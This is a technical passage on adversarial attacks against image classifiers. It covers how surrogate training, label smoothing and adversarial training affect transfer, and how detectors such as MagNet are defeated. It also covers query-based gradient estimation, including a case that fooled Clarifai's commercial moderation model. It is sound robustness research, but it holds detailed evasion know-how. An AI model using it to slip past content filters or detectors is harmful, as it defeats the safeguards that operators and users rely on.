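The table shows the percentage of untargeted adversarial examples made on a ResNet-18 surrogate for CIFAR-10 that fooled a VGG-16 target. The figures for ordinary targets are at a budget of 8/255, and the range covers the weakest and strongest smoothing. The figures for smoothed targets come from a separate experiment, probably with the same budget.

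| Surrogate's training loss | Target trained with cross-entropy | Target trained with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Label smoothing | 44.8 to 46.8 | 46.7 |

Label-smoothed networks are poor surrogates for both ordinary and smoothed targets. The matching surrogate does about 25 points better than the mismatched one against ordinary targets, but about 26 points worse against smoothed targets, so the 25-point gap can't be taken as the benefit of matching the loss. An attacker who learned that the target had been trained with label smoothing, and copied it, would have been worse off for using the information. Targeted attacks show the same pattern. Against the smoothed target, the ordinary surrogate succeeded 34.6 per cent of the time and the smoothed one 11.9 per cent.

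This result fits poorly with the theory of Zhang and colleagues, who attribute transfer mainly to gradient alignment and to the surrogate's smoothness, meaning how slowly its loss gradient changes as the input moves. Label smoothing made their surrogates smoother and raised their average alignment with the smoothed target from 0.014 to 0.022. By both measures, the label-smoothed surrogate should have transferred better, but it did much worse.

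Both alignments are close to zero, so the difference between them may mean little. Resembling a label-smoothed network's gradient may also give no advantage. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that adversarial examples made on an ordinary network fooled a heavily smoothed one. Its explanation is that smoothing changes the gradient's direction, so the gradient usually points the wrong way for an attack even though adversarial examples exist. If so, a smoothed surrogate's gradient resembles its target's, but following it is a poor way to attack either network.

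The smoothed loss is also a poor choice of attack loss. Take ten classes and $s = 0.1$. A network that gives the true class a probability of 0.9999 and splits the rest evenly has a smoothed loss of 1.14, because the loss penalises overconfidence. A network that gives the true class 0.45 and one rival 0.46, with the rest split evenly, misclassifies the input but has a lower loss, 1.13. An attacker who maximised the target's exact training loss on the surrogate could therefore make the surrogate more certain of the right answer. The squared loss had the same defect in the two-input example. An attacker can avoid it by using ordinary cross-entropy or a margin loss in step 4.

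### Better surrogates than a copy

The best surrogates in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were trained with objectives that their targets did not share. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, minimises the loss at the worst nearby setting of the parameters instead of at the current one. Jacobian regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the logits' gradients with respect to the input. Against the VGG-16 target trained with plain cross-entropy, at a budget of 8/255, attacks from a surrogate trained with the same loss succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time. SAM raised this to 94.1 per cent, Jacobian regularisation to 91.3 per cent, and the two together to 96.6 per cent.

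The combination also reached 96.9 per cent against the label-smoothed target. It did better than a surrogate trained the same way as the target against both targets trained on images with patches removed and targets trained on images blended from two others. An attacker could use it without knowing which of these targets they were attacking. The best single method depended on the data. SAM generally beat Jacobian regularisation on CIFAR-10 but lost to it on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attacker already knows what kind of images the target classifies, so this dependence doesn't make the training loss more useful to know.

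Alignment and smoothness together accounted for 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in success among the surrogates. As the budget for attacks on VGG-16 grew from 4/255 to 16/255, the correlation between success and alignment fell from 0.92 to 0.82, while the correlation between success and smoothness rose from 0.61 to 0.77. A larger budget lets the attacker move further from the original image, so it matters more that the surrogate's gradient stays reliable along the way.

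An attacker may do better by stopping the surrogate's training early. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that doing so makes the surrogate's loss less sharply curved. A plain iterated attack on such a surrogate transferred nearly as well as a more elaborate attack that averages gradients over successive steps. *Going Further* (2023) found that transfer peaks at the point in training when the sharpness of the surrogate's loss falls, and that seven training methods that reduce sharpness all produced better surrogates. On this evidence, an attacker who copied the target's training procedure exactly would often train the surrogate for too long.

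A random forest gives the attacker no comparable loss to copy, because it classifies by a vote among decision trees and its developer doesn't fit it by gradient descent on a loss. On the digits, every surrogate that Demontis and colleagues tried raised the forests' error from 2 per cent to between 47 and 57 per cent at a budget of 2. A forest that gave the same answer for every image would also be wrong about half the time. Some of the trees split on whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, a threshold that almost any change to a black pixel will cross. On the malware data, where the attacker changes only a few features, the forests' error stayed between 2 and 15 per cent.

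*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) attacked language models that sort network traffic into harmless and malicious. Averaged over eight combinations of model and dataset, examples made on a logistic regression succeeded 50.5 per cent of the time, and examples made on XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, succeeded 50.1 per cent of the time. The two surrogates have very different architectures but probably shared a loss, since logistic regression minimises cross-entropy and XGBoost classifiers usually do too. The comparison therefore shows that an attacker need not copy the target's architecture, but it provides little evidence about whether copying the target's loss helps.

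Nor does a shared loss close the gap between architectures. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review with its own benchmark, examples made on four convolutional networks at once fooled each of those networks at least 99.4 per cent of the time. They fooled a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, only 32.2 per cent of the time. All five networks had standard training, which normally means cross-entropy or something close to it. (Whether the developer used adversarial training is another matter, and *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that it separates surrogates more sharply than the family of architecture does.)

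### Which attack loss to use on the surrogate

A white-box attacker can stop as soon as the target misclassifies the input. In a transfer attack, an input that barely fools the surrogate may not fool the target, because their decision boundaries differ slightly. Demontis and colleagues therefore use the whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in its wrong answer.

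The two-input classifier from earlier shows why. Suppose it is now the surrogate, with score $2x_1 - x_2$, and the target's score is $2x_1 - 0.8x_2$. Both correctly classify the same input as before, $(1, 0.5)$. Changing each coordinate by just over 0.5 fools the surrogate, but near $(0.5, 1)$ the target's score is still about 0.2, so the target still classifies the input correctly. If the attacker uses the full budget of 0.6, the input becomes $(0.4, 1.1)$ and the target's score falls to $-0.08$, so the target is fooled too.

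This makes some attack losses less suitable for transfer than for white-box attacks. A margin loss that is cut off at zero, like two of those in Carlini and Wagner's comparison, gives the attacker no reason to go beyond the surrogate's boundary. Without the cut-off, the attacker can keep improving the loss by moving the input further past the boundary.

Cross-entropy has a related weakness when the attacker wants a particular wrong class $t$. Its slope with respect to that class's logit has size $1 - p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the surrogate assigns to $t$. The slope is steep at first but shrinks towards zero as $p_t$ approaches 1, and eventually rounds to exactly zero. From then on, the attack can still lower the other logits but no longer raises the logit of $t$.

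Maximising the logit $z_t$ avoids this, because its slope is always 1. It should therefore work better in long targeted attacks, where the surrogate predicts the target class early and the attacker needs to keep going. The advantage should be smaller in short runs of PGD with signed steps, where the slope is less likely to have rounded to zero. Targeted transfer has plenty of room for improvement. With ordinary surrogates and a budget of 8/255, Zhang and colleagues made VGG-16 predict the target class only 32.7 per cent of the time, less than half their untargeted rate. They left changes to the attack loss for later work.

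## Does it help to know how a defended target was trained?

Copying the target's training loss helped against some of the ordinary classifiers in the last section and hurt against others. A developer who expects attacks may use adversarial training instead. The loss formula is usually still cross-entropy, but the objective adds an inner maximum, the highest loss that any allowed change to a training image can produce. An attacker who knows the whole objective knows the norm and budget of those changes, and how the developer searched for them.

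### Why the inner maximum changes the gradient

A small invented example shows how this part of the objective can affect transfer. Each image has four pixels and belongs to class $+1$ or $-1$. In class $+1$, a broad pattern raises all four pixels by 0.2, and two fine patterns each raise two pixels by 0.05 and lower the other two by 0.05. In class $-1$, all three patterns are reversed.

Suppose the broad pattern is missing from some images, while the fine patterns are always present. Ordinary training then favors a classifier that relies on a fine pattern. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 does not, because an attacker can reverse a fine pattern in any image by changing each pixel by 0.1. The same attack only halves the strength of the broad pattern.

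Now take three linear classifiers. The adversarially trained one has weights $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and, to keep the arithmetic simple, ignores the fine patterns completely. Ordinary network A has weights $(6, -4, 6, -4)$, which is the broad pattern plus five times one fine pattern. Ordinary network B has weights $(6, 6, -4, -4)$ and relies on the other fine pattern. The attacker computes the signed step on one network and applies it to another. With a budget of 0.1, the target's score for a class $+1$ image falls by these amounts:

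| Surrogate | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target A | Ordinary target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary A | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Ordinary B | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

An attack built on an ordinary surrogate fools a target that uses the same fine pattern and has no effect on the others. An attack built on the adversarially trained surrogate lowers the score of every target, but only a little. An image with all three patterns starts with a score of 0.8 on the adversarially trained target and 1.8 on the ordinary ones, so this attack needs a budget above 0.2 to fool the adversarially trained target and above 0.45 to fool the ordinary ones.

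Deep networks are more complicated than this example, and adversarial training rarely removes fine patterns completely. Still, the example gives an attacker reason to consider how closely the surrogate resembles the target and how large the budget is, as well as how the target was trained.

### Copies of a defended network

The cleanest test with real images comes from Mądry and colleagues, who attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network both directly and through copies of it. With full access to the network, seven steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255 lowered its accuracy from 87.3 to 50.0 per cent. When they ran the same attack on a copy adversarially trained from a different random start, the original network's accuracy under the resulting images was 64.2 per cent. It was 86.0 per cent when the copy had been trained only on natural images.

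The two copies had the same architecture and the same cross-entropy loss, so the 21.8-point gap between them comes from the inner maximisation. An attacker who knew the whole objective could do about 62 per cent of the damage done by an attacker with the parameters. One who knew only the loss formula and trained a surrogate in the ordinary way would have done about 3 per cent.

How the developer approximated the inner maximum also matters. Mądry and colleagues trained some networks against the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and others against PGD. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of one network on adversarial examples made with seven steps of PGD on another, independently trained network. All the networks have the same wide architecture.

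| Surrogate's training | Ordinary target | FGSM-trained target | PGD-trained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 56.5 | 86.0 |
| Against FGSM | 51.3 | 0.0 | 86.3 |
| Against PGD | 79.7 | 71.6 | 64.2 |
| No attack | 95.2 | 90.3 | 87.3 |

The matching surrogate is the best one in every column. An attacker who knew only that the target had been "adversarially trained", and guessed PGD when the developer had used FGSM, would have done worse than with an ordinary surrogate. The FGSM-trained network had learned to recognise the narrow range of changes FGSM makes. It classified 95.1 per cent of FGSM examples correctly, which was higher than its accuracy on unaltered images. It classified none of the examples correctly when PGD had full access to the network.

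An attacker who can see the target's answers may not need to be told how it was trained. Examples from an ordinary surrogate fool the ordinary target every time and the PGD-trained target hardly ever, so the attacker could tell the two apart with a few trial submissions. An attacker with three submissions per image could also send one from each surrogate, and would succeed at least as often as someone who knew which surrogate to use and sent only that one. Knowing how the target was trained helps most when the attacker has a single attempt and can't test it first.

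The choice of attack loss also affected transfer. When Mądry and colleagues generated examples on the adversarially trained copy, 30 steps of PGD on Carlini and Wagner's margin loss reduced the target's accuracy to 78.7 per cent, while seven steps on cross-entropy reduced it to 64.2 per cent. With full access to the target, the two losses had worked about equally well (46.8 per cent accuracy after 30 steps on the margin loss and 45.8 per cent after 20 steps on cross-entropy). The margin loss probably transferred worse because of its cut-off, which the previous section described as a weakness in transfer attacks.

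### Robust ImageNet models

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and defences have improved since 2017. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran thirteen attacks on ImageNet classifiers, including some of the strongest on the RobustBench leaderboard. Eleven of the attacks use surrogates, and two of those also query the target. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and an attack counted as a success if it changed the target's answer, even if the original answer was wrong.

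When the surrogates were trained ordinarily, even basic adversarial training of the target stopped most of these attacks. LGV, which retrains a surrogate at a high learning rate and collects the resulting sets of weights, succeeded 87.39 per cent of the time against an ordinary ResNet-50 but 2.17 per cent against a defended network. Running the nine pure transfer attacks for five times as many steps didn't make up for the mismatch between surrogate and target, and raised their success against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by at most about three percentage points.

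Djilani and colleagues then replaced the ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones. For most attacks, the old and new surrogates had the same architecture, a wide convolutional network called WideResNet-101-2. The change raised success against robust targets by an average of 6.42 percentage points across attacks and targets, but lowered it against the ordinary ResNet-50 by an average of 35.19 points.

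| Attack | Target | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | Swin-L (robust) | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| BASES | Swin-L (robust) | 1.26% | 12.55% |
| GHOST | ResNet-50 (ordinary) | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| BASES | ResNet-50 (ordinary) | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| LGV | ResNet-50 (ordinary) | 87.39% | 81.34% |

GHOST attacks many random variants of one surrogate, and BASES uses the target's outputs to weight several surrogates. Swin-L is a large vision transformer.

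Swin-L is hard to fool with any attack. Even AutoAttack, which had the target's parameters, changed its answer on only 25.98 per cent of the images. GHOST's success rate of 8.16 per cent with the right kind of surrogate is about a third of that, compared with about a fiftieth with an ordinary surrogate. The BASES figures are weaker evidence because its ordinary ensemble had ten networks and its adversarially trained one had only two, so the smaller ensemble may explain some of the fall from 81.08 to 17.94 per cent against ResNet-50.

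LGV was one of only two attacks that didn't consistently gain at least two points from an adversarially trained surrogate. Djilani and colleagues suspect that LGV's extra training reduces the surrogate's robustness before the attack begins. That would also explain why LGV still worked well against the ordinary ResNet-50. If they are right, a surrogate's advantage depends on what it has learned by the time of the attack, so an attacker can lose that advantage by training it further.

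They also measured gradient alignment on 1,000 images. Robust targets' gradients aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures and sizes. We would expect this from the four-pixel example, where adversarially trained networks share the broad pattern.

One of the defended targets combined an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. It ranked second on the leaderboard, but did worse against seven of the attacks than networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary network, which resembles the attackers' ordinary surrogates. An attacker who knew only that such a target was "defended" might well choose the wrong surrogate.

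### When the adversarially trained surrogate always wins

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, reach a different conclusion. They trained 36 ImageNet architectures adversarially and took ordinary versions of the same architectures from a public library. They chose four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, and used both versions of each. Their attack, MIG, adds up gradients of the network's output along a path from a black image to the real one. They tested it on 2,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

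| Surrogate | Accuracy left, ordinary targets | Accuracy left, adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |

The adversarially trained surrogates did better against both kinds of target, by 6.3 and 34.9 points. An attacker in this setting should use one against either kind, so learning how the developer trained the target would not help on average. In *RobustBlack*, by contrast, the attacker has to know or guess how the target was trained, and a wrong guess against an ordinary target makes the attack much less effective.

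Awad and colleagues describe their result as a paradox: defending one network makes it a better tool for attacking others. They add that attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates transfer even better to adversarially trained targets than to ordinary ones. That claim depends on the measure used, because the adversarially trained targets were less accurate before the attack, which lowered their accuracy by about 51 points and that of the ordinary targets by about 52.

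One of at least three possible causes of the disagreement with Djilani and colleagues is how robust the targets were. Awad and colleagues trained their networks against changes of only 2/255, then attacked with changes of 16/255. Twenty steps of PGD at 5/255, with full access, left all 36 networks below 13 per cent accuracy, so they had very little robustness at 16/255. The strongest targets in *RobustBlack* still gave the same answer on about three-quarters of the images under AutoAttack at 4/255. This difference in robustness alone could explain why the gain against defended targets was 35 points in one study and 6 in the other.

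A larger budget may also help explain why adversarially trained surrogates overtook ordinary ones against ordinary targets, but it can't fully explain it. In the four-pixel example, the adversarially trained surrogate has a weak effect on every target, so it causes errors only when the budget is large. But a large budget helps ordinary surrogates too. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used an ordinary surrogate to fool a VGG-16 network 42.3 per cent of the time at 4/255 and 90.6 per cent of the time at 16/255.

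Similarity between the surrogate's and target's architectures may account for much of the rest. Awad and colleagues' full results cover 32 pairings of a surrogate architecture with an ordinary target, and the adversarially trained surrogate did better in 27. Four of the five exceptions are between architectures they identify as close relatives, such as DenseNet121 attacking DenseNet201 or a tiny vision transformer attacking a larger one. These pairs are like ordinary networks that rely on the same fine pattern. In *RobustBlack*, the ordinary target was a ResNet-50 and most of the surrogates were wide ResNets, which are also close relatives. Neither study varied architectural similarity, budget and degree of robustness separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

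Awad and colleagues' explanation is that adversarially trained networks rely on whole objects, which all networks have to recognise, while ordinary networks rely on texture. They illustrate this with maps of the pixels that most influence each network. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, and the ordinary one on feathers and patches of background. This agrees with the gradient alignments in *RobustBlack*, but a few example pictures are weak evidence for a claim about 36 architectures.

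### Objective or architecture?

Results from Mądry and colleagues and from Awad and colleagues allow a comparison between matching the target's objective and matching its architecture. For CIFAR-10, "different architecture" in the table means a network ten times narrower than the target. For ImageNet, it means using a vision transformer to attack convolutional networks. The figures are the target's accuracy under attack, in per cent. The ImageNet column averages Awad and colleagues' results for seven adversarially trained convolutional targets.

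| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Same objective, same architecture | 64.2 | 9.0 |
| Same objective, different architecture | 72.1 | 23.8 |
| Ordinary training, same architecture | 86.0 | 46.7 |
| Ordinary training, different architecture | 86.4 | 49.4 |
| No attack | 87.3 | 63.8 |

In the two studies, matching the training objective lowers the target's accuracy by a further 22 and 38 points when the attacker already has the right architecture, and by 14 and 26 points when the architecture is wrong. Matching the architecture lowers accuracy by a further 8 and 15 points if the attacker also matches the objective, but by only 0.4 and 2.7 points otherwise. The 15 points are a rough estimate, because the ImageNet figures for a different architecture come from a single small transformer in its two versions. Still, matching the objective helps more than matching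 the architecture in both studies, so an attacker who could learn only one of the two facts about a defended target would gain more from learning the objective.

Mądry and colleagues generated attacks from a convolutional network of a different design only on MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Their target classified 98.8 per cent of unaltered digits correctly. The strongest attack from an adversarially trained copy reduced its accuracy to 95.7 per cent, and the strongest from the other design reduced it to 95.4 per cent. Both drops are too small for the comparison to reveal much about architecture.

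### Secret detectors and substitute data

These experiments don't measure the effect of matching the training data, because the surrogates and targets were trained on the same standard datasets. Some tests of detectors do measure it. A detector is meant to recognise adversarial examples so that the system can reject them, and its developer may publish how it works but keep its weights secret.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner attacked ten such defences. Their limited-knowledge attacker knows what the defence is and how the developer trained it, but doesn't have the weights or the exact training data. The attacker's surrogate is a copy trained on separate data of similar size and quality. All the attacks aim for a chosen wrong class.

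One defence by Grosse and colleagues retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half and gave the attacker one half and the defender the other.

| Attacker | Success rate | Mean $\ell_2$ change |
|---|---|---|
| Has the original classifier, unaware of the defence | under 1% | 2.05 |
| Has the defended network's parameters | 100% | 2.26 |
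| Knows the defence, trains a copy on the other half of the data | 98% | 5.3 |
| Same split-data test, neither network defended | 98% | 5.1 |

The rise from under 1 to 98 per cent can't be credited to knowing the training method alone, because the informed attacker also made changes more than twice as large. Carlini and Wagner don't report how the unaware attack would do with changes of that size. The last two rows make a fairer comparison. An attacker who lacks the parameters but can copy the defended model's training needs a change of about 5, only 4 per cent larger than without the defence. The attack also succeeded when the attacker and the target shared no training images.

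An attacker needed even less data to defeat another detector, which compares the features of a new image with those of the training images and rejects the image if too few are close. The defender used 95 per cent of the MNIST training data, and the attacker built a copy of the detector from the other 5 per cent. The attack succeeded with changes to the images no larger than those made by an attacker with full access. A small sample was enough here, but it came from the same collection as the defender's data, and MNIST digits resemble one another more than photographs do.

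According to Carlini and Wagner, the defence that held up best randomly switches off parts of the network and rejects images on which its answers vary too much. Even an attacker with full access can't predict the random choices, so Carlini and Wagner looked for image changes that work on many random versions of the network at once. These changes also transfer well, so keeping the weights secret added little to a defence that was already random. On MNIST, examples made using a copy trained on different data succeeded 90 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of the time when the changes were 15 per cent larger.

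*MagNet* (2017), by Meng and Chen, depends more on secrecy. It leaves the classifier unchanged and adds auto-encoders, networks trained to reproduce their input. Some act as detectors and reject any image they reproduce badly. Others act as reformers and pass their reproduction to the classifier in place of the image. The defender trains several reformers and picks one at random. Meng and Chen claim protection only against attackers who know the classifier's parameters but not the auto-encoders'.

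Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 auto-encoders of their own and minimised

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 \;+\; c\sum_j \ell_t\big(R_j(x')\big) \;+\; d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\ 0\big)$$

Here $R_j$ is a reformer, and $\ell_t$ is a margin loss that falls as the score for the target class $t$ rises relative to the other classes. $D_j$ is a detector's score, $\tau_j$ is the level above which it rejects the image, and $c$ and $d$ set the balance between the terms. The attacker looks for one small change that still works after every reformer and passes every detector in the local collection, expecting it to get past the defender's too. As a safety margin, the attacker sets the local detectors to reject 1 per cent of natural images, while the defender's reject 0.1 per cent.

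The attack on MagNet succeeded 99 per cent of the time on MNIST and 100 per cent on CIFAR-10. Compared with attacks on the unprotected classifiers, the average change to an image was 37 per cent larger on MNIST and 50 per cent larger on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that attacking a copy of the defence works better than attacking an unprotected classifier. This is plausible, but they give no success rate for an attack on MagNet that ignores its auto-encoders.

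The attack loss does not include the loss that the defender used to train the auto-encoders. The attackers needed to know that the defense used reformers and detectors, and to be able to train similar ones. For MNIST they used Meng and Chen's published code, so their copies had the same training loss as the originals, and they did not test whether a different loss would have worked as well.

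## What can an attacker do with loss values obtained by queries?

Attackers use surrogates because they can't compute the target's gradients. If they can submit inputs to the target and learn the loss for each one, they can instead measure how small changes to an input affect the loss and use those measurements to build the adversarial example.

An attacker can get loss values from queries in two ways. If a service returns class probabilities, the attacker can compute the cross-entropy loss from them. If a service trains models on its customers' data, it may report the loss directly so that customers can see whether training is working.

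### Measuring a gradient

The simplest measurement is a finite difference. The attacker raises one input number by a small amount $h$, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Suppose a service returns only the probabilities of the two-input classifier from the earlier example, with score $2x_1 - x_2$ and input $(1, 0.5)$. With $h = 0.1$, the loss is 0.168 at $(1.1, 0.5)$ and 0.241 at $(0.9, 0.5)$, so the first component of the gradient is about $-0.37$. Two more queries give a second component of about 0.18. The exact gradient is $(-0.365, 0.182)$. The signs agree, so the attacker reaches the same adversarial example as someone who has the weights.

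An input with $d$ numbers needs $2d$ queries for each gradient. That is 1,568 for an MNIST digit, 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image, and 301,056 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. PGD needs a new gradient at every step, so ten steps on CIFAR-10 take 61,440 queries.

*Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number of queries by changing a random group of $k$ pixels together. Two queries then give the group's average derivative, and the total falls to about $2d/k$. However, every pixel in a group moves the same way. If four pixels have derivatives 3, 1, 0.5 and $-0.5$, their average is positive, so the attacker raises all four. The loss then rises by four units per unit of budget instead of five, but the attacker uses two queries instead of eight.

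The attacker can also form groups using principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which a set of images varies most. The attacker then measures the slope of the loss along only the leading patterns. Finding these patterns requires images that resemble the training data.

An attacker can also measure along random directions. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017) derives this method by replacing the loss at $x$ with its average over random points around $x$. If $u$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ sets the spread, the gradient of that average is

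$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\sigma u)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\sigma u)\,u\big]$$

The right-hand side contains no derivative of $L$, only its values. The attacker draws $n$ directions, queries the target on both sides of $x$ along each one, and averages:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

If the loss is roughly linear nearby, the cosine between this estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/(n+d)}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, 50 directions (100 queries) give a cosine of about 0.13. In the label-smoothing experiments described earlier, the average alignments between surrogates and their target were much lower, at 0.014 and 0.022.

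The table shows Bhagoji and colleagues' success rates for untargeted attacks, with perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The figures for principal components come from an earlier version of their paper, *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

| Estimate | MNIST queries | MNIST success | CIFAR-10 queries | CIFAR-10 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
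| One step, each pixel separately | 1,568 | 92.9% | 6,144 | 86.0% |
| One step, random groups of eight | 196 | 61.5% | 768 | 66.8% |
| One step, principal components | 200 | 88.1% | 800 | 66.9% |
| Many steps, each pixel separately | 62,720 | 100% | 61,440 | 100% |
| Many steps, random groups of eight | 8,000 | 98.4% | 7,680 | 99.0% |
| Many steps, random directions | 8,000 | 96.7% | 7,680 | 88.0% |

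Representative data raised a one-step attacker's success rate by 27 points on MNIST but didn't help on CIFAR-10. When the attacker took more steps, measuring random groups of pixels worked almost as well as measuring every pixel and took about an eighth as many queries, because errors in one estimate matter less when the attacker soon makes another.

Loss values can also make up for not knowing how the developer trained the target, which was important in choosing a surrogate. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against an iterated attack. They succeeded on 57.3 per cent of images using the network's parameters and on 54.6 per cent using gradients estimated from queries. Both figures probably include the roughly 21 per cent of images that the network already got wrong unaltered. The query attack did not use the knowledge that the network was adversarially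 trained, but it needed 61,440 queries per image. With about 8,000 queries, its success rate fell to 51.3 per cent using principal components and 42.4 per cent using random groups.

### Cross-entropy against the logit gap

All the attacks in the table used the gap between logits. An attacker who sees only probabilities can recover this gap by taking logarithms, because the softmax shifts every logit by the same constant:

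$$\log p_j - \log p_y = z_j - z_y$$

The earlier version of the paper also ran the attacks with cross-entropy. These are the success rates on a CIFAR-10 network called ResNet-32, with each pixel measured separately:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, one step | 49.1% | 86.0% |
| Untargeted, ten steps | 62.0% | 100% |
| Targeted, one step | 23.8% | 23.0% |
| Targeted, ten steps | 100% | 100% |

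Cross-entropy works much worse than the logit gap in untargeted attacks and just as well in targeted ones. Bhagoji and colleagues explain that on a confident network, the probability of the true class may not change at all when the attacker alters one pixel, so the estimated derivative is zero. They had to use a probe a hundred times larger for cross-entropy than for the logit gap.

Rounding can hide changes in the true class's probability when a network is very confident, which also affects white-box attacks. With two classes and a lead of 20 logits, that probability rounds to exactly 1, and it stays at 1 if the lead widens to 20.1. The same change lowers the wrong class's probability by about 10 per cent, which is easy to detect. A targeted attack uses the wrong class's probability.

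The sizes of the changes support this explanation. In the one-step untargeted attack, the average $\ell_2$ change was 217 with cross-entropy and 410 with the logit gap, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. If the cross-entropy attack left roughly half the images almost untouched, we would expect an average change about half as large and a success rate of about half, which matches the results.

The network's developers presumably trained it with cross-entropy. An attacker who learned this, and so estimated the gradient of the training loss at the true label, would have succeeded 62 per cent of the time instead of 100. White-box attackers can avoid the rounding by reading the logits, but a query attacker depends on how precisely the service reports small probabilities.

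So an obvious defence is for the service to round the probabilities it returns. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded them to two decimal places, none of their attacks succeeded more than 28 per cent of the time. But they kept the attack settings unchanged, and an attacker who knew about the rounding could try larger probes and might succeed more often.

### A commercial image classifier

Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked two kinds of commercial model sold by Clarifai, one that detects images unsuitable for work and one that moderates other content. Both returned a confidence score for each category. The researchers took the logarithms of the scores and estimated the gradient of the gap using random groups. Against the model for detecting unsuitable images, they succeeded on 95.2 per cent of their images, using about 200 queries and a minute per image. In one example, the moderation model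 changed its label for a photograph of a drug and a syringe from "drug" with confidence 1.0 to "safe" with confidence 0.67 after 197 queries, with each pixel changed by at most 16 brightness levels.

The 95.2 per cent success rate is 20 images out of 21. A 95 per cent confidence interval for such a small sample runs from about 76 to nearly 100 per cent, and the researchers chose the images themselves. Even the lower end would be high for people who knew nothing about the training set. They didn't need to know the training loss either, because the logarithm of $p_j/p_y$ is positive exactly when the wrong class has the higher score, whatever loss Clarifai used in training.

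### Scores without gradients, and labels without scores

Later attacks use the scores without a gradient. Square Attack, one of the four parts of AutoAttack, changes a randomly placed square of the image, submits the result, and keeps the change if the attack loss improves. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives the function that Square Attack minimises as the true class's score minus the highest other score, which is the margin loss with its sign reversed. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) report in *Square Attack* that the attack needs 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on ImageNet than the best earlier attack of its kind. Gradient masking does not affect Square Attack because it never uses a gradient.

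The exact formula matters even less in this kind of search. The attacker only checks whether a change improved the attack loss, so any two losses that rank images in the same order produce the same attack. With two classes, cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin does, so the attacker keeps the same squares under either, unless rounding hides the difference. With more classes, the rankings can differ, and the margin is the safer choice for the same reasons as in white-box attacks.

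Some services return only a label, which isn't enough to compute a loss. The attacker can build a crude substitute by submitting 100 slightly noisy copies of an image and counting how many the target gets wrong, but this takes 100 queries for each value. If the service returns a ranked list of labels, the position of the attacker's desired class provides some of the missing information. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack designed for that case.

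Early comparisons made scores look extremely valuable. Bhagoji and colleagues reported that the boundary attack, a random walk that uses only labels, could take up to 1.2 million queries and needed about ten times as many as their score-based attack to cause an error with the same amount of change to the input. Label-only attacks have improved a great deal since. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports that treating the search as an optimisation problem instead of a random walk cut the number of queries significantly. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, a survey of 164 attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a service that reveals only the score of its top answer. A label-only attack called SignFlip mostly beat the adapted attack in targeted attacks of up to 100,000 queries.

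That result means that nobody had yet found a good way to use a single score. Having the score can't hurt an attacker, who could ignore it and run SignFlip. The survey found only one earlier attack designed for services that return a few top scores, although such services are common.

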